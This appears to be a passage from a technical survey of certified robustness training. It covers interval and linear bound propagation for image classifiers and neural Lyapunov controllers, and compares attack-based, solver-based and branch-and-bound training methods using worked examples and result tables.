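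Jovanović and colleagues tested how jumps and tightness trade off by deliberately loosening IBP. When they widened every range by a fixed amount before each ReLU, the bounds were looser but still free of jumps, and certified accuracy fell to 80.0%. In other versions, the widening varied in a sawtooth pattern up to that same amount, which made the bounds tighter than with fixed widening but introduced jumps. Certified accuracy was slightly higher, at 81.8%, with few jumps, but only 57.0% with a thousand times as many, and in that case the results varied widely between runs. So a tighter bound can make up for some jumps, but not for very many.

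The faults in CROWN are hard to remove. Always using the line x + w, for instance, gets rid of the switch between lines but creates a new jump at the point where a neuron turns off. None of the sensible combinations of lines produced a bound that beat IBP. Nobody has shown exactly how much of the difference each cause explains. Tight bounds are better for proving things, but a bound used to train a network also has to be easy to optimize by gradient descent.

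### Between the attack and the bound

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so a natural training target is a value between the two. This value is not a guaranteed bound. The final proof is still valid because it comes from a separate verifier after training.

*Certified Training* (Müller et al., 2022) introduced SABR, a method that trains on small boxes. SABR first runs a PGD attack to find a bad image inside the full box, then places a much smaller box around that image and trains on the IBP bound over the small box. The ranges start out narrower in a smaller box, so the network needs weaker constraints to keep them narrow. The small box is likely to contain or lie near the worst image, but this is not guaranteed.

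*TAPS* (2023) divides the network instead of the box. It uses IBP to push ranges through the first layers, then runs an attack that searches the resulting ranges for the worst input to the remaining layers. IBP's errors grow exponentially with depth, so stopping it early avoids most of them, and the attack's underestimate of the worst case partly cancels the rest. Gradients don't normally pass through a search inside a computed range, so the method adds a rule, the gradient connector, to carry them from the second part of the network back to the first.

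De Palma and several co-authors found a simpler recipe in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). Let d_attack be the true class's lead over a rival on the attacked image, and d_bound the certified lower bound on that lead. One of their losses, CC-IBP, trains on the average

(1 − p)·d_attack + p·d_bound

Setting p = 0 trains on attacks alone, and p = 1 trains on bounds alone. Since d_bound is never above d_attack, raising p can only make the loss more pessimistic. If the attack finds a lead of 2 and the bound is −4, then p = 0.1 gives 1.4. The true minimum lies between −4 and 2, so some value of p would match it exactly, but that value is unknown and differs from image to image. In practice, the researcher tunes a single p for all images. A related method, MTL-IBP, averages the two losses instead of the two leads.

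The comparison by Mao and colleagues includes small boxes, TAPS and MTL-IBP, but not CC-IBP. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Training method | Standard, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 88.7 | about 0 | 78.7 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 | 57.1 | 48.3 | 32.6 |
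| Small boxes (SABR) | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| TAPS | 74.4 | 61.3 | 50.0 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |

With small boxes around the images, mixing attacks and bounds is clearly better than using bounds alone, by 8 points of certified accuracy and 11 of standard accuracy for MTL-IBP. With large boxes, mixing them still improves standard accuracy but barely changes certified accuracy. Some of the progress reported earlier was due to poor tuning of the older methods. *Certified Training* had reported that training on small boxes beat every earlier method in every common setting. When Mao and colleagues tuned IBP with the same care, it certified 93.8% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, slightly more than the 93.7% from training on small boxes.

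They also measured how tight each trained network's interval bounds were compared with the best possible bounds. For small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. Tightening the bounds further lost more certified accuracy than it gained, because the final verifier used much better bounds than IBP and could also split the problem. For large ε, there was no such clear relation, and all the networks had much tighter bounds. Training therefore needs to make the bounds only as tight as the final verifier requires, since tightening them further restricts the network needlessly.

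Certified training also reduced the number of neurons that switch on or off within a box, which are the ones branch-and-bound may have to split. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many of these neurons as a network trained with an advanced attack method. Training on attacks also reduced their number compared with ordinary training, but by less.

Later work has made the ranking of methods less certain. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue against comparing methods at a single setting each, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched each method's settings automatically and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. The search often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, and recent progress was smaller than the literature suggests,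 especially for large ε. No method was best throughout. Small boxes generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy was high. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes variation between training runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point may mean little.

The field still builds on combining attacks with bounds. Two papers from 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, bring in attacks differently, through distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

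### What changes in control

An image classifier needs bounds only on small boxes around its images. The robustness claim fixes the size of these boxes, ε, so shrinking them would weaken the claim. A stability proof has to cover the whole region of interest, and Shi and colleagues point out in their 2024 work on control that bounds computed over all of it at once are extremely loose. Certified training therefore has to work on pieces of the region, which can be as small as the designer likes because dividing the region doesn't change the claim.

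Cutting the input region into smaller boxes is practical in control because a control problem has only a few inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Image researchers had to rely almost entirely on the network's weights to get tight bounds. In control problems with up to about eight dimensions, using more boxes can also tighten the bounds.

The region is also known in advance, so the boxes that a controller trains on cover exactly the states that the verifier will check. A classifier meets new images at test time, and what it learned about the training images may not carry over. However, a controller must meet a stricter standard. Certifying 64% of the images is a good result for a classifier, but a single state inside the sublevel set that violates the condition breaks the stability proof. The designer can then only fix the violation or lower the threshold ρ to exclude that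 state.

Training a neural controller with a Lyapunov function uses no labels, so it has no counterpart to the term that rewards correct classification or to the drop in standard accuracy that made certified training unattractive for images. Shi and colleagues must instead add a term that rewards a large region, because a Lyapunov function that is above ρ almost everywhere meets the condition trivially and certifies almost nothing. Training that restricts the networks too much would result in a smaller certified region or a slower controller.

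IBP's success with images seems unlikely to carry over to Lyapunov proofs. A classifier can narrow its output ranges by giving nearly the same scores throughout each small box, which is the behavior we want. A Lyapunov function has to fall along every trajectory, so it can't be flat across the region. The proof also depends on the difference between the function's values at two successive states, which interval arithmetic bounds poorly, as the scalar example showed.

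The case against linear bounds may also be weaker for controllers, which have layers of about 8 neurons. For three such layers, the limit on the polynomial degree is 384 instead of 60,000. CROWN's jumps remain, however, and the comparison is rough because the closed loop chains several networks together with the physics.

The penalties on looseness need more care. The area penalty requires only the range of each neuron's input over a box, so it applies to a controller without change, but it covers only the ReLUs. For the pendulum, part of the looseness comes from sin θ, and for a given range of θ, changing the weights cannot tighten the lines that bound it. A penalty on the widths of the ranges can also fall without making the proof easier. Multiplying V and ρ by 0.01 makes V's ranges a hundred times narrower, but it shrinks the slack in the stability condition by the same factor.

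## 2019 to 2024: From exact solvers in the training loop to cheap attacks and one final proof

Until 2024, researchers hardly used bounds when training neural controllers to be provably stable. Most relied on counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which alternates between a learner and a solver. The learner adjusts the networks by gradient descent until the stability condition holds on a set of sample states. The solver then searches the whole region for a state that violates the condition. Any such state is added to the samples and the learner starts again, until the solver shows that no violation exists, which completes the proof.

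CEGIS needs no separate proof at the end, but the solver has to run after every round of training. The solver's speed therefore limits which machines the method can handle.

### Exact solvers in the loop

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which checks whether any real values make a logical formula true. The formula states that the Lyapunov condition fails. dReal either proves that no state satisfies the formula or returns a state that satisfies it within a small tolerance. The returned state may not actually violate the condition, but it does no harm as an extra training sample.

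The paper treats time as continuous, so the condition concerns V's rate of change, and V needs smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The controllers were mostly linear and started from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design that works well near the equilibrium. On the pendulum, learning took 25.5 seconds and dReal took 0.6 seconds. On a two-link robot with four state variables, learning took 6,000 seconds and dReal took 458 seconds. For that robot and for a six-dimensional model of a hovering aircraft, Chang and colleagues had to relax the condition slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

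Later tests were less favourable. Wu, Clark and colleagues, in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), reran the method with a limit on the pendulum's torque, and it succeeded in 20% of runs. On the cart-pole, a four-dimensional system in which a moving cart balances a pole, one run made 167 calls to dReal in two hours, or one every 43 seconds, without reaching a proof. The neural network was not the only cause, since even with the plain LQR controller, dReal failed to finish within two hours on cart-pole states whose coordinates all lie within 0.15 of the equilibrium. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still lists scalability as a problem of SMT solvers.

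Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used mixed-integer programming instead. A ReLU network is linear once we know which neurons are on, so the program has one binary variable per neuron and is otherwise linear. The solver returns the state with the largest violation in the box or proves that there is no violation. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and V's neurons count twice because the program evaluates V at both the current and the next state. For a 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables, the total is 116 neurons.

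The method requires the dynamics to be piecewise linear too, so Dai and colleagues trained another small network to approximate them. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. The proof covers only the approximation, and when they simulated the original equations, V sometimes rose along a trajectory, although the drone still reached its target.

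They tried two ways of learning from the solver. The usual way is to add the violating states to the training set. The alternative is to reduce the largest violation directly. Once the solver has found the worst state, one can hold its pattern of active neurons fixed, which turns the maximum into an explicit formula in the weights. Gradient descent takes one step on this formula, and then the solver runs again. These are the average times on fairly small boxes:

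| System | State variables | Adding violating states | Reducing the largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | no result in 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The table omits two runs on the 2D quadrotor in which adding states did not finish within six hours, and the last row is based on only three runs. On a larger box, the 2D quadrotor took a day with either method. Dai and colleagues suspect that adding states fails on the largest system because of overfitting. Each solver call yields a limited number of states, and the networks learn to satisfy the condition at those states while violating it badly elsewhere. If that is right, finding many counterexamples may help more than finding a few of the best ones.

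### Attacks take over most of the search

Wu and colleagues kept a mixed-integer solver but no longer needed a network to model the dynamics. They cut the region into pieces and, on each piece, enclosed the true equations between linear lower and upper bounds. If the solver returned a state that violated the condition only because of these bounds, they split the piece further. They started with about 400 pieces for the cart-pole and 512 for the six-dimensional vertical take-off aircraft, and each piece needed its own mixed-integer program. When Yang and colleagues later timed this verifier on finished models, one check took 448 seconds for the cart-pole and 1,935 seconds for the aircraft.

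Waiting half an hour for each batch of counterexamples would make training too slow, so Wu and colleagues used PGD attacks for most of the search. They ran the solver only after a fixed number of training steps. They added the violations PGD found to a pool and sampled from it at random for later batches. They kept the solver's counterexamples in every batch because PGD had already missed them once.

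Using attacks made training much faster and gave better results. On the pendulum, the whole procedure took 8.1 seconds on average and always succeeded. With the solver as the only source of counterexamples, it took more than 300 seconds, succeeded in 80% of runs and certified a smaller region. On path tracking, where a vehicle must follow a curve, the solver-only version succeeded in 10% of runs, and its certified region had an average area of 1.1, compared with 8 or 9 with attacks.

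Wu and colleagues also tried dReal in the same procedure. It was slightly faster than their own solver on the pendulum but never succeeded on the cart-pole within two hours. Their solver succeeded on the cart-pole every time, in 0.9 hours on average, though the certified region was small, with a volume of 0.021 in a box of volume 16. They also reported success on the aircraft after 13 hours, but that result depended on the coding error described earlier.

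Wu and colleagues were also early in putting a certified bound into the loss. For the cart-pole they used the term

ReLU(−V_low)

where V_low is a lower bound on V over the region, computed with alpha-beta-CROWN. The term is zero once the bound shows that V is nowhere negative. As Shi and colleagues point out, the bound concerns only V's positivity and not its decrease. The V of Yang and colleagues is positive by construction and doesn't need such a term.

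### Training on attacks alone

Yang and colleagues removed the solver from training. In each round, their method runs two PGD searches and then several passes of gradient descent on all the violating states found so far.

The first search sets the threshold ρ. It starts from many points on the boundary of the region of interest B and moves them along the boundary towards lower values of V. Then

ρ = γ · (lowest value of V found on the boundary)

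with a factor γ greater than 1. In the earlier example with V as the squared distance and B as the square from −1 to 1, the lowest value on the boundary is 1, at the middle of each side. With γ = 1 the sublevel set is the disc that the older methods certify. With γ = 2 it covers the whole square except the four corner points. PGD may miss the lowest boundary point and set ρ too high. The older methods, which rely on the sublevel set fitting inside B, could not tolerate such an error in the final certificate. Here it is harmless, because ρ is only a target for training and the verifier later tests its own values.

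The second search looks for violations by starting from random states in B and trying to maximize the violation loss, ReLU(g(x)). As before, g(x) is the minimum of ρ − V(x) and the violation at x, except that the distance by which the next state leaves B is now multiplied by a fixed weight c₀. A state outside the sublevel set has V(x) ≥ ρ, so its loss is zero whether or not V decreases at the next step.

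Inside the sublevel set, the minimum determines how training repairs a violation. Let ρ = 1 and take a state x whose successor x⁺ stays in B but has a V that is 0.3 too high. If V(x) = 0.5, the loss is 0.3 and gradient descent lowers V(x⁺) relative to V(x), as intended. If V(x) = 0.9, the loss is only 0.1 and comes from the term ρ − V(x), so gradient descent raises V(x) until the state is outside the sublevel set. Training therefore drops states near the edge from the sublevel set when fixing their violations would be harder.

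If this were the whole loss, training could give up nearly everything. Yang and colleagues therefore choose candidate states xᵢ that they want in the region of attraction, and add

L_roa = Σᵢ ReLU( V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1 )

which is zero once all the candidates are in the sublevel set. Candidates scattered over the box could pull the region's shape in conflicting directions. Yang and colleagues instead take them from a single level set of the Lyapunov function that belongs to the LQR controller, so that all of them are equally far out by that measure. Once training has produced a reasonable region, they can pick new candidates slightly outside it and continue.

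They also start with a small B and enlarge it gradually, as Dai and colleagues had done. The total loss is

L = Σ (violation losses) + c₁·L_roa + c₂·‖θ‖₁ + c₃·L_obs

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all trainable parameters. L_obs appears only in output feedback. It measures how far the observer's estimate of the next state is from the true one, and without it training easily diverges.

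At least in the published algorithm, the attack can make an existing violation worse but can't find one from a starting point that satisfies the condition. The violation loss is zero wherever the condition holds, so PGD has no slope to follow there. Wu and colleagues ran PGD directly on the difference between V(x) and V(x⁺), which generally has a slope even where the condition holds.

### What the weight penalty does to the bounds

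The L1 penalty, c₂·‖θ‖₁, is the term in the loss that Yang and colleagues added to make verification easier. They describe it as an indirect way to lower the networks' Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network can amplify a change in its input.

The penalty is also closely related to interval bounds. An affine layer turns a box of radius r into one of radius |W|r. If r is the same in every direction, the radii of the layer's outputs add up to r times the sum of the absolute weights, so the penalty on a first layer is proportional to the total width of its ranges. The penalty also limits the width after several layers. In an m-layer ReLU network whose absolute weights add up to T, no output has a radius greater than (T/m)^m times the input radius. With three layers and T = 30 that factor is 1,000, so the limit is weak by itself, but it falls quickly as T falls.

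Narrower input ranges also tighten linear bounds. For a ReLU whose input range contains zero and has midpoint μ and radius r, the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper linear bound is (r² − μ²)/(2r), which is at most r/2.

But the L1 penalty doesn't measure looseness, so it can shrink weights that cause none. The neuron from the discussion of IBP-R computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 1, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the area between its bounding lines is 4. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the L1 penalty lowers both weights and the constant by 0.1, which reduces the area to 3.5. The same step size on the area penalty reduced it to 2.3, partly because that penalty is steeper and partly because it raises the constant instead of lowering it. If the constant is 5 instead of 1, the neuron is always on and its bounds are exact. The area penalty is then zero, but the L1 penalty still shrinks the weights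 by the same amount.

Penalizing the controller's weights can even make a proof harder. In the scalar system from the background section, the controller's only weight is its gain k, and the closed-loop factor is a = 1 − k. Reducing k from 0.3 to 0.01 raises the number of interval boxes from 3 to 99. If V has to shrink by a tenth at each step, the condition holds for every k from about 0.051 to 1. Attacks find no violation in this range, so a penalty on k would push it down to about 0.051, where no slack is left. A real controller has many weights, and some may add steepness without making V fall faster, so the penalty could still help on balance.

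The L1 penalty, like a penalty on the widths of the ranges, can fall just because V and ρ shrink together, which doesn't help the proof. For both quadrotors, V is quadratic and contains no neurons, only the matrix R. Dividing R by 10 makes V about 100 times smaller, apart from the small fixed term εI.

Yang and colleagues report no experiment without the L1 penalty, so its effect on verification is unknown. A penalty that measures looseness directly, as IBP-R's does, would avoid at least the first of these problems. No published Lyapunov work seems to have added such a penalty, based on either IBP or CROWN, to attack-based training. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* instead uses networks whose design limits how steep they can be.

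### The final proof

The search for the largest provable ρ, described earlier, starts from the value at the end of training. Bisection works because lowering ρ only removes states from the sublevel set, so a proof for one threshold covers every lower one. For instance, if the verifier succeeds at ρ = 1 and fails at ρ = 2, seven more runs determine the threshold to within 0.01.

Loose bounds can lengthen the proof, and because a run can also fail by timing out, they can shrink the certified region too.

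Verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum, 39 seconds for path tracking, and 1.1 hours for the 2D quadrotor, which has six state variables. With output feedback, it took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor. These were the first formal proofs for neural controllers with output feedback.

The certified regions vary greatly in size. Shi and colleagues later estimated that the pendulum's region covered 239 of a total area of 576, compared with 53 for the best available model from Wu and colleagues. For the quadrotor with output feedback, they estimated a volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, about seven millionths of the box. Volumes shrink fast in eight dimensions, so the box scaled down to that volume would still have sides 23% of their original length, but the region is small for 8.9 hours of computation.

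To compare the verifiers separately from the training, Yang and colleagues also ran theirs on models that they had trained with the code of Wu and colleagues:

| System | alpha-beta-CROWN | Mixed-integer verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 129 s | 448 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 217 s | 1,935 s |

Most of the 11.3 seconds for the pendulum is the program's start-up time. For the aircraft, both verifiers used the region with the coding error, to keep the comparison fair. The advantage of alpha-beta-CROWN grows with the size of the system. Hardware may explain some of this advantage, since alpha-beta-CROWN runs on a GPU and Wu and colleagues ran their solver on CPUs. On the pendulum and path tracking, the new condition also certified a larger region for the same networks.

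### The case for attacks, and what a clean attack leaves open

Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks that take little compute, together with regularisation, are enough to guide training, and that the compute-intensive verifier need not run until the end. Their results support this for systems with up to eight dimensions. However, they also changed the stability condition when they dropped the solver from training, and with the older condition, training failed on the quadrotor under both state and output feedback.

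They also cite COLT and IBP-R as similar findings, but both penalise loose bounds, so they only weakly support using attacks and a plain weight penalty. Controllers trained on attacks are probably easier to certify than image networks trained that way only because the verifier can split the controllers' state space.

The most obvious reason to train on attacks is speed. A PGD step needs only the gradient of the loss at a point, and a GPU can process a large batch of points at once. Experiments by Wu and colleagues show how much time this saves compared with an exact solver.

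Attacks also avoid distorting the objective. An attack measures the violation at actual states, so a controller that satisfies the condition everywhere has zero loss and training doesn't change it. A loose bound on the violation can be positive for the same controller, so training on the bound would keep changing a controller that already works. This could shrink the certified region, much as training on loose bounds reduced the standard accuracy of image classifiers.

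Attack-based training also avoids tying the networks to one kind of bound, which IBP training can do, so the networks benefit from any later improvement in the verifier.

An attack that finds no violations does not show that the certified bound is tight. The three controllers in the scalar example all have a violation loss of zero, although one needs 3 interval boxes and another 99. Gradient descent does not favor the one that is easiest to verify, since the loss is flat between them. Shi and colleagues make the same objection to CEGIS in general, arguing that removing counterexamples does not make the certified bounds tight enough for efficient verification, because training never takes those bounds into account.

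This matters most when the final proof fails. If the verifier finds a violating state, the designer can add it to the training set and continue. If the verifier runs out of time, the designer has no such state to train on, and more attacks may not find one. The designer can then lower ρ and accept a smaller region, give the verifier more time, or increase the L1 penalty, which may tighten the bounds.

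## 2024 to 2026: Training on certified bounds with branch-and-bound

Even without a violating state to train on, the designer can use gradient descent to directly lower the bounds of boxes where they are too high. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, November 2024) proposed this method and called it CT-BaB. A longer version, with Haoyu Li as an additional author, appeared at a conference on learning and control in June 2026.

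CT-BaB keeps a list of boxes that cover the region of interest B. It trains the controller and the Lyapunov function on a certified bound over each box, and it halves the boxes whose bounds remain too high. Training starts from random weights instead of the LQR solution that earlier methods used.

### The loss

The method uses the violation function g from the background section. At each state, g is the smaller of ρ − V(x) and the violation, which adds the shortfall in V's decrease to the distance by which x⁺ leaves B. For a box b, let ḡ(b) be a certified upper bound on g over the box. The loss is

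L = average over boxes of ReLU(ḡ(b) + ε) + λ · max ReLU(g(x_b) + ε) + L_ROA

where x_b is the worst state that a PGD attack finds in box b, ε = 0.01 is a margin, and λ = 10⁻⁴. The last term keeps the certified region large.

The formula doesn't specify what the maximum ranges over, but it is presumably all the boxes in a training batch. If so, the attack term matters more than its weight suggests. A batch contains 30,000 boxes, so each box's bound has a weight of 1/30,000 in the average. The worst attacked state has a weight of 1/10,000, three times as much.

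Shi and colleagues include the attack because removing actual violations is easier than making their absence provable. The attack term speeds up the removal, while training on the bounds makes the absence provable. The attack also helps with boxes whose bounds are still positive when training ends. If it finds no violation in such a box, the verifier may still prove the condition by splitting the box further. The attack takes 10 steps inside each box, with a step size of a quarter of the box's size.

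As the formula stands, the margin ε only raises the minimum V that the loss targets for boxes outside the sublevel set, from 1 to 1.01. Inside the set, ρ − V(x) is positive and the other part of g is never negative, so g cannot fall below zero. A box there adds at least ε to the loss even after it has passed, and this constant has no gradient. A margin on the decrease itself would be impossible to satisfy near the equilibrium, where V is almost zero and can barely decrease.

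Training does not constrain V outside B, so V could become small there, and a controller could appear to decrease V by driving the state out of B. To prevent this, when bounding the decrease, Shi and colleagues also require V(x⁺) to be at least ρ + ε whenever x⁺ lies outside B. With ρ = 1, a state with V(x) = 0.5 that leaves the box then counts as a violation of at least 0.51, in addition to the distance term.

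### Why a bound has a gradient

CROWN builds its bounds from matrix multiplications, additions and the slopes of lines, so the software that differentiates a normal loss can also differentiate these bounds. Li and colleagues consider this differentiability a key practical advantage over solvers like dReal. One pass of bound propagation takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

The scalar system from the background section shows what this gradient does. The controller is u = −k·x, the closed loop multiplies the state by a = 1 − k, and V = x² with κ = 0. On a box from l to h, with l > 0, the linear upper bound on V(x⁺) − V(x) is

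(h − l)²/4 − (1 − a²)·l²

and its derivative with respect to k is −2a·l². On the box from 0.5 to 1 with k = 0.1, the bound is 0.015, so the box fails, and the derivative is −0.45. One gradient step of size 0.1 raises k to 0.145, and the bound drops to −0.005. The box now passes without a split. Attack-based training would have left k unchanged, because V already fell at every state in the box. In a network, the gradient can also tighten the bounds, for example by moving a neuron's switching point out of a box.

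### The grid and the splits

A single bound over all of B would be far too loose to train on, so CT-BaB begins with a grid. The designer chooses a maximum side length, and the program cuts dimension i into

mᵢ = ⌈(length of B in dimension i) / (maximum side length)⌉

equal segments, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The number of boxes is the product of the mᵢ. Shi and colleagues choose the side length so that the first boxes fill one or two batches. For the pendulum, whose region is 24 units wide in both directions, a side length of 0.1 gives 240 × 240 = 57,600 boxes. The actual number was 58,080, and for path tracking it was 40,400. These are one less than 241² and 201², so the program may leave out the cell around the equilibrium, where the bounds can't pass.

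The six-dimensional quadrotor starts with a much coarser grid. Its region is 1.5 m wide in each position, π radians in tilt, 8 m/s in each velocity and 6 radians per second in rotation. A side length of 0.7 gives

3 × 3 × 5 × 12 × 12 × 9 = 58,320

boxes, and the actual number was 46,336. The rule applies the same side length to metres, radians and speeds, so it depends on the units. The later splits can correct a bad choice.

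Splitting begins after 100 training steps. In each batch, the program replaces every box whose bound on g is still positive with its two halves, so the boxes in the dataset always cover B and overlap only at their faces. Each failing box is halved once per pass through the dataset. Boxes that pass stay in the dataset because later changes to the weights may make them fail.

To choose where to cut, the program tries every dimension. For each dimension j it computes the loss of the two halves that a cut along j would produce, and it keeps the cut with the lowest total:

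best j = the j that minimises L(lower half) + L(upper half)

For a system with d dimensions, this requires 2d new bounds per failing box, or 12 for the six-dimensional quadrotor. The GPU computes them in parallel. Li and colleagues instead describe the method with the verifier's own rules, which cut the longest side or the side with the largest product of slope and length. Those rules need no new bounds, but they give only a rough estimate of a cut's effect, which CT-BaB measures.

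Each split adds one box to the dataset. In the first version, the quadrotor's dataset grew from 46,336 boxes to about 34 million. Storing them takes only about 1.6 gigabytes, since a six-dimensional box is 12 numbers, but a pass over the dataset grows from two batches to more than 1,100. The program splits the quadrotor's boxes until step 5,000, so late in training it sees each box only a few times.

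On the quadrotor, Shi and colleagues tried a fixed grid of 65 million boxes, which is simpler than splitting boxes during training. They separately tried a version that always cut each box along its longest side. Neither produced a controller that the verifier could certify.

The small boxes are mostly where at least one coordinate is close to its equilibrium value. For the pendulum with the generous torque limit and for path tracking, they cluster around the equilibrium itself, as expected, because the slack shrinks there. For the pendulum with the strict torque limit, they cluster where the angular speed is near zero, probably because the motor can barely lift a rod that is horizontal and at rest, so V can only fall slowly there. The evidence for the quadrotor is weaker, because even if boxes were spread evenly over six dimensions, 47% of them would have at least one coordinate with a magnitude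 below a tenth of its maximum.

### One box through two rounds

Take a system with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, in which each step multiplies both by a. Let V = x₁² + 4x₂², ρ = 1 and κ = 0. As in the scalar case, the linear upper bound on V(x⁺) − V(x) has a simple form. With w₁ and w₂ for the lengths of the box's sides, and l₁ and l₂ for their lower ends, both positive, it is

[w₁²/4 − (1 − a²)·l₁²] + 4·[w₂²/4 − (1 − a²)·l₂²]

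For simplicity, we leave out the margin and the attack, count a negative bound as zero loss, and start the controller at a = 0.8.

The box runs from 0.2 to 0.7 in x₁ and from 0.05 to 0.35 in x₂. V is at most 0.98 there, so the whole box lies inside the sublevel set and must satisfy the decrease condition. Its bound is 0.135, so it fails, and the program tries both cuts:

| Round 1 | Lower half | Upper half | Total loss |
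|---|---|---|---|
| Cut x₁ at 0.45 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.117 |
| Cut x₂ at 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.080 |

It cuts x₂, although x₁ is the longer side, because V is steeper in x₂ and the bound is therefore looser in that direction.

Before the halves come up again, gradient descent on this and other boxes has strengthened the controller to a = 0.75. The upper half's bound is now −0.0025, so it passes. Neither the cut nor the training would have been enough alone. With the old controller this half was at 0.013, and with the new controller the uncut box would still be at 0.131. The lower half is at 0.063 and needs another cut:

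| Round 2 | Lower half | Upper half | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut x₁ at 0.45 | 0.016 | −0.055 | 0.016 |
| Cut x₂ at 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.070 |

This time the program cuts along x₁. After two rounds, it has split the original box into three, and two of them pass. The third covers a quarter of the original area and goes into the next round with a bound of 0.016.

### How the bounds are computed

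CT-BaB uses the shortcut described earlier, computing the final bound on g with CROWN and the ranges inside the networks with IBP. This saves computation, and Shi and colleagues, citing Jovanović and colleagues, think it may also make the bounds easier to optimise.

The IBP ranges can be much too wide because they pass through the controller, the physics and then V, but this does less harm on small boxes. Even if IBP makes a range five times too wide, halving the box still halves the range. For a smooth operation such as a sine, the gap between the bounding lines shrinks with the square of that range. The bound therefore keeps CROWN's advantage that the error falls by a factor of four with each halving, though the error starts out larger.

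For output feedback, which the 2026 version adds, g has the same form but more operations inside it. The observer updates its estimate x̂ by

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ_obs(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ_obs(x̂, 0)

where y is the sensor reading, h(x̂) the reading that the observer expects, and φ_obs a small network. If the reading is exactly as expected, the last two terms cancel and the observer relies on the physics alone. Shi and colleagues give the quadrotor four laser beams, spread evenly across 27 degrees to either side. For a drone at height p and tilt θ, a beam at angle α measures (p + 1)/cos(θ − α), clipped to between 0 and 5. CROWN then needs lines for the cosine, the division and the clipping.

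The first version gives the settings for state feedback:

| Setting | Pendulum and path tracking | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 6 |
| Controller | 4 layers, 8 neurons in each hidden layer | 2 layers, 8 neurons in each hidden layer |
| Lyapunov function | network with hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons | quadratic, with a 6 × 6 matrix R |
| κ | 0.001 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 for the pendulum, 0.02 for path tracking | 0.005 |
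| Splitting | from step 100 until training finishes | from step 100 to step 5,000 |
| Threshold ρ in training | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold ρ in the final proof | 1 | 0.9 |

The controllers use ReLUs, and the networks for V use leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative input through. Training ran on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

The values of κ come from Yang and colleagues. With κ = 0.001, the proof guarantees only slow convergence, with V falling below 1% of its starting value within 4,603 steps, or 230 seconds for the pendulum. The actual controller may be much faster. With κ = 0, the inequality as written guarantees only that V never rises. Convergence also requires V to fall strictly away from the equilibrium, and a bound proves this only where the bound is strictly below zero.

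### Keeping the region from collapsing

Training could meet the condition trivially by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, which would shrink the sublevel set to almost nothing.

Loose bounds make this worse than it is in attack-based training. Suppose V falls everywhere in a box, but a loose upper bound on the violation is 0.3. Suppose also that V is at least 0.9 in the box, so ρ − V is at most 0.1. The smaller of these two upper bounds is a valid bound on the minimum, so ḡ is 0.1 and its gradient comes from ρ − V. Gradient descent then raises V until the box is outside the sublevel set, even though the controller already works there. Attack-based training would not do this, because an attack would find no violation in the box.

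CT-BaB counters this with L_ROA. At each step it draws n random states from B, where n is the batch size, and counts how many have V below ρ. If their share is below a target, it adds

L_ROA = (0.1/n) · Σᵢ ReLU(V(xᵢ) − ρ + ε)

and otherwise it adds nothing. For example, let the target be 50% and suppose that 40% of the states are inside. A state with V = 1.5 then contributes 0.51 to the sum, and gradient descent lowers V there. Once half of the states are inside, the term switches off and the bounds take over.

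The formula in both versions has V(xᵢ) + ρ − ε inside the ReLU, but it is explained as penalising states with V above ρ − ε, which requires V(xᵢ) − ρ + ε, as above. With the printed sign, the ReLU would have no effect, since V is never negative and ρ − ε is 0.99, so the term would push V down at every sampled state, including those already well inside the sublevel set. A program with the printed sign would still enlarge the region, because the gradient for states outside the sublevel set is the same with either sign.

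Shi and colleagues set the target as high as training allowed, at 50% to 90% for the pendulum and path tracking and 10% for the quadrotor. Training may miss these targets, and the quadrotor's certified region in the first version filled only about 2% of B. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.9 for the final proof accounts for at most about a quarter of the lost volume, so L_ROA was probably still active when training ended. Increasing the weight on L_ROA doesn't always fix this. In the two simplified versions that failed on the quadrotor, the sublevel set had nearly vanished, and with a larger weight, training didn't converge and left many actual violations.

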